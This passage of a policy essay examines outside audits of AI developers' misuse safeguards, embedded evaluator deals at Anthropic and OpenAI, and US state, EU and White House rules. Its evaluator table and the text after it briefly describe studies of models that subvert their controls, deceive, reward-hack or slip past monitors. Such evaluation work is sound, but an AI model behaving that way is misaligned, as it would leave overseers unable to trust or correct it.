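Brundage and colleagues grade outside audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation more broadly. The auditor takes still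 less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 can rule out deception by the company on anything material.

The table applies the levels to the claim "the classifier runs on all public traffic". The particular checks are illustrative.

| Level | What the assessor uses | What the assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The developer's list of routes and its summary figures, with test inputs from ordinary accounts | The classifier reacted on each listed route on the test dates, and nothing in the figures contradicts the claim |
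| AAL-2 | Settings, change history, classifier logs, billing counts and staff interviews | Scores matched traffic on every known route from January to June, if the records are genuine |
| AAL-3 | Data that the assessor extracts from the servers, and its own search for routes | The assessor found no unscored route, and this does not depend on the developer's list |
| AAL-4 | Records that the developer could not have falsified | The developer has not hidden any material amount of unscored public traffic |

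At AAL-1, a developer that had forgotten about a route could pass the assessment without being dishonest. Moving to AAL-2 makes the largest practical difference, because the assessor can then compare the logs with billing records. Higher levels mainly protect against a developer that is trying to mislead the assessor.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and recommend research and early pilots to change that. The coverage claim shows some of the obstacles. A developer that wanted to hide a route could supply a false traffic count to match its false logs. To rule this out, the assessor would need a count that the developer could not alter, from every computer that serves the model, including those in partners' data centres. The assessor would also have to examine secret code and customers' conversations without creating a new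 way for them to leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share, but the assessor would need a reason to trust the summary.

Even at AAL-4, an assessor could confirm this claim and miss the gap at Anthropic, because contractor traffic is arguably not "public". The assessor would also have to ask whether the claim covers the right traffic.

### The agreements of late 2026

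In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model follows its developers' intentions) and tests of the safeguards. The evaluators are supposed to watch models during training, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. In principle, this covers all three questions. But Anthropic says many details are unsettled and no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement doesn't establish that Accenture will get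 the live settings or the classifier logs.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part. The descriptions below draw on the evaluators' announcements and on the OpenAI text quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms | Model behaviour or safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people, four months, two public reports | Behaviour, and the monitoring meant to detect it |
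| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed | Access to checkpoints and monitoring records for that run; a second assessment, of monitors, awaits agreement | Behaviour, with more on monitoring if the second goes ahead |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Tests of behaviour |
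| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Behaviour |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out and whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to check whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. If those tests miss deception, OpenAI may design its monitors for the wrong threat.

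However, OpenAI chose to begin with models in training and internal use. None of the four descriptions includes the classifiers that should stop a member of the public from getting help with a pathogen or an exploit, or a count of the traffic those classifiers score. thezvi also observes that none of the evaluators is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Even if they all went perfectly, these assessments would not show whether the misuse safeguards on GPT-6 Astra have run continuously since September.

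Apollo's two reports will be the first real test of the arrangement. A four-month period starting at the announcement would end in mid-March 2027, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo gave no starting date. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

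### Who chooses what the evaluators see?

Critics of OpenAI's agreements object mainly to those limits. According to UA.News, Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

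That last rule may do more damage than the approved list. Suppose 200 people work on a developer's safeguards and three of them know that somebody has misapplied a flag. An assessor who interviews ten of the 200 at random has only about a 14 per cent chance of meeting any of the three. Even an assessor who can interview anyone would therefore probably miss them, and so depends on one of them coming forward. Employees are less likely to do that if the company will hear about it first. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

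Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but its criticism is based on terms that the companies themselves announced. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

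OpenAI replied to Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The need to protect model weights and customer data justifies a secure room and a record of what each evaluator opens, but it doesn't explain why an engineer needs permission to say that a monitor was broken.

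Publication raises the same problem. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, with METR approving the final text. Amodei wants Anthropic to keep a right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

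Apollo's agreement with OpenAI similarly bans redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. It cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that a question remained open, which is better than a report that leaves the question out. However, the developer can still use a refusal to keep a bad finding from becoming more than a suspicion.

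Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a working jailbreak, as long as the delay has a fixed limit, but if the finding is that a classifier was off last spring, there may be nothing left to fix. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter or redacted version. Someone outside management could then see what management had removed.

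### Payment, other business and scarce experts

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings.

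Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide reports that the company and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A report that embarrassed Anthropic could put that business at risk even if the evaluation fee was safe. Goodfire's position is awkward too. thezvi thinks its work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

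Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, an evaluator with no connection to any developer may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues therefore want mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

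In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl doubts that a market of auditors can work, and compares it with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could take their business elsewhere if an agency refused the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, but they would lose a client immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away. Scholl expects private AI auditors to check the legal minimum and compete on speed and cost. He is arguing against a proposal for government-licensed verifiers, but the same incentive exists wherever a developer picks and pays its auditor.

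If auditors were assigned at random, developers could no longer threaten to take their business elsewhere. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That objection matters a good deal for red teaming, where a more inventive attacker finds more, but much less for checking that every exchange has a classifier score, which any competent auditor should do in the same way. A regulator could assign auditors at random for that check and let developers hire the best red teamers.

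Red teamers also need an exception to the letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings, at least if the ban is read literally. Anthropic's bounty pays people only when they break something, which gives them a reason to try hard. The ban makes more sense for whoever signs the overall conclusion.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but money doesn't quickly solve the shortage of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, but worries that they will befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. When two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, they had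 six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The shortage is worst for questions about purpose and design, where an assessor may need to understand pathogens, exploits or a model's internal activity. It is a weaker excuse for missing failures of operation. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to system-level work, and large audit firms already employ many people who can compare a billing record with a log. An auditor with those skills and access to both records could have found Anthropic's contractor gap without knowing any biology.

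## What do laws, codes and voluntary agreements require to be assessed?

No American law yet requires an AI developer to admit such an auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in January 2028. Most American rules concern frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, discussed earlier, is one example. The table compares the main instruments as they stood in December 2026.

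| Instrument | In force | Question it reaches | Who answers | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | All three, at least in part | The developer, usually with some outside evaluators | Before release, then at least yearly | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Operation, against the developer's own framework | The developer | At each new model, with a yearly review of the framework | The public; some summaries go to the state's emergency office |
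| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Operation, against the developer's own framework | The developer | Much as in California | The public and state officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Operation, against the developer's own framework | An independent auditor | Yearly | State officials; the public sees a redacted version |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027 | None by compulsion | A verifier designated by the state, if a developer hires one | No set interval | No duty to publish findings |
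| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Operation, if a developer orders an audit | A registered auditor | No set interval | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, not binding | Operation | An internal team and an outside auditor | Not stated | A committee of the company's board |

### Whether promises were kept, and whether they were enough

If a rule requires a developer to be assessed against its own framework, the assessor checks whether the company kept its promises, but not whether keeping them all would make its safeguards good enough.

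Suppose two developers each leave 0.4 per cent of their traffic unscored. In its framework, the first promises to run biological classifiers on all outside traffic, and the second promises "appropriate monitoring". A compliance auditor would have to report a failure at the first developer and might find nothing wrong at the second, although the public is equally exposed to both.

The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer the phrase "may consider" to a specific number. Stelling and colleagues found that phrase in many company policies even before the law took effect.

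Compliance checks can still find serious failures. For example, an auditor could have found the gap on the contractor platforms by comparing Anthropic's promised inventory of deployed models with its traffic logs.

### Europe's two yearly questions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify how strong a safeguard has to be. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

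The Code covers learned controls directly. Signatories must use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, and the Code's examples include refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Each developer sends the AI Office a report on its model, in which it must justify accepting the remaining risk and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are similar to the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

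The developer must also assess its framework at least once a year, judging separately whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has adhered to it. No American instrument in the table requires both judgements.

But the developer makes both judgements itself, using limits that it largely sets. The Code's rule on those limits, as quoted by METR, requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to other things, such as risk estimates. A developer could therefore state precisely how dangerous its model is without stating how many attacks its classifiers must stop.

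Commitment 8 of the Code requires someone, such as the head of internal audit, to give the board or a similar body assurance that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk are adequate. This assurance covers both design and operation, but it has to come from outside the company only "as appropriate". Developers must, however, have independent evaluators test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

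### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to using third parties to assess how well its safeguards work. A developer could still comply if its framework said that it rarely uses third parties for this.

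Before releasing a new model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it also sends the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Anthropic's contractor platforms show how useful regular reports on non-public use might be, although a company cannot report a gap it hasn't noticed.

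New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of those two states with Illinois by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Illinois adds an audit requirement, but law firms describe its scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a yearly audit of compliance with all the Act's obligations, together with an assessment of the developer's internal compliance controls. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on frameworks. Under Skadden's reading, an auditor might examine whether existing products are connected to the classifiers and also who checks that new ones are. Neither reading requires the auditor to decide whether the classifiers are good enough.

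Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor tests whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor who found the 0.4 per cent gap in the example would have to decide whether it was substantial. The gap is small by volume, but it might include every exchange on one unprotected route.

The law is stronger on access. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. That should let the auditor compare records, which Brundage and colleagues place at their second level of assurance. *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, says that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send the audit to the state's emergency agency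 and attorney general.

### California's narrower audit

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly disclaims any such requirement.

SB 813 instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state designates independent verification organisations. Each must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest. Legislators will learn how these organisations test models, but not necessarily what they find. A developer has one legal reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from the model, a court may treat an audit that follows a recognised standard as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

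Earlier versions of the bill went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which private organisations would have certified models under plans to keep risk acceptable. In a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered two kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines only an audit of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and omits the audit against a safety standard, which could have tested whether safeguards suffice.

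AB 1405 uses the same definition, which may cover safeguards promised in a developer's own framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with that framework. If the developer promises a classifier, running it is arguably necessary for compliance with state law, and an auditor could test it under AB 1405. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to report whether the company followed its internal safety protocols and to list any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is a good rule, but the report goes to the company, which presumably already knows what evidence or access it withheld.

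The state has already started revising this arrangement. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that an order Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also asked experts for stronger proposals. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) quotes one idea, under which verification organisations would have checked developers' frameworks against standards that the organisations themselves considered adequate.

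The experts' report in November proposed that the state choose the standard. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, summarises the proposal, under which the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent verification from training through deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An auditor could then fail a developer whose promises were too weak, if the state's standard were demanding enough. The proposals have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until 7 December.

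*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53's approach as a first step. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on government to verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen the system of evaluators this approach needs. It also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

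The weak point in this defence is verification. If a company falsely claims in its framework that a classifier runs everywhere, officials who see only published documents and quarterly summaries cannot tell. Disclosure will provide evidence of what companies claim to do, but much less evidence of whether their safeguards work until somebody checks the underlying records.

### The White House accord

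President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

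The accord's wording is close to the auditors' definition of operating effectiveness, and it covers monitoring as well as blocking. It is more direct on this point than any of the state laws. But the company decides what its safeguards are intended to do, so a classifier that screens only for biological weapons is operating as intended when it does not flag a question about nerve agents.

The accord also sets no interval for these assessments, no penalty and no technical standard for the auditor, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law may later make sense. The missing detail matters, since the published descriptions of OpenAI's first embedded assessments leave out its misuse classifiers.

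### What control catalogues tell auditors to examine

An auditor who needs more detail than these texts provide could use a general control catalogue, which lists the controls an organisation should have and how to check each one. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one for companies that build AI models, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*.

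Its entry on input filters tells auditors to check that the company has technical protection against hostile prompts, including prompts in several languages and in images. Auditors should also check that the company regularly red-teams its models, acts on the findings and monitors the filters with metrics. The entry on outputs is similar. Neither entry sets a minimum recall or a limit on false positives, or tells auditors to send the model any prompts.

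A classifier that stops 60 per cent of attacks could satisfy much the same audit items as one that stops 98 per cent, if both developers test, document and try to improve their classifiers. The auditor must confirm that coverage of prompt attacks is "adequate", but has to decide what that means. An entry on agents comes closer to testing a learned control, because auditors must evaluate the model's refusals and output filters, but it also has no pass mark.

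For yearly independent assessments, the catalogue directs auditors to existing certificates. These include ISO 42001 (a standard for how an organisation manages AI) and SOC 2 reports, which are weak evidence about misuse safeguards.

Other entries fit safeguards better. Auditors should check that company policy names the model changes, such as retraining, that trigger a new audit. They should also check the company's model inventory for omissions by comparing it with training logs and deployment systems, just as the earlier check compares traffic routes with billing records.

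### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that disclosure alone is too easy to manipulate. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. It predicts, plausibly, that without third-party verification California will enforce SB 53 mostly in egregious cases.

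A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement, and auditors know this. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. A mandate would only partly reduce this pressure if each developer could still choose its auditor, so the November proposals suggest that the state consider assigning auditors.

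The main argument for keeping audits voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in a proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. It also argues that the proposal presents a sequence of steps as if they could all begin at once. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, concede that even the best current assessments lack features standard in other industries. If a law required audits too early, companies might buy cheap certificates that reassure the public but involve little testing. Detailed rules about safeguards could also become obsolete as the technology changes.

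This argument is strong for assessments of whether safeguards suffice, because experts still disagree about which requests a model should refuse and how much risk is acceptable. A compulsory verdict would therefore depend heavily on who gave it. The argument is much weaker for checks of coverage, which need only ordinary auditing skills.

Illinois has therefore chosen a reasonable place to start, and developers have until 2028 to prepare. The larger problem with its law is that a developer can pass an audit more easily with a vague framework than with a precise one. The state could correct this by requiring every framework to specify the traffic, the period and the measure of success for each safeguard, as suggested earlier for control objectives. It would not have to decide how safe a model must be, and a framework that promised only "appropriate monitoring" would fail to meet the requirement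 before the audit began.
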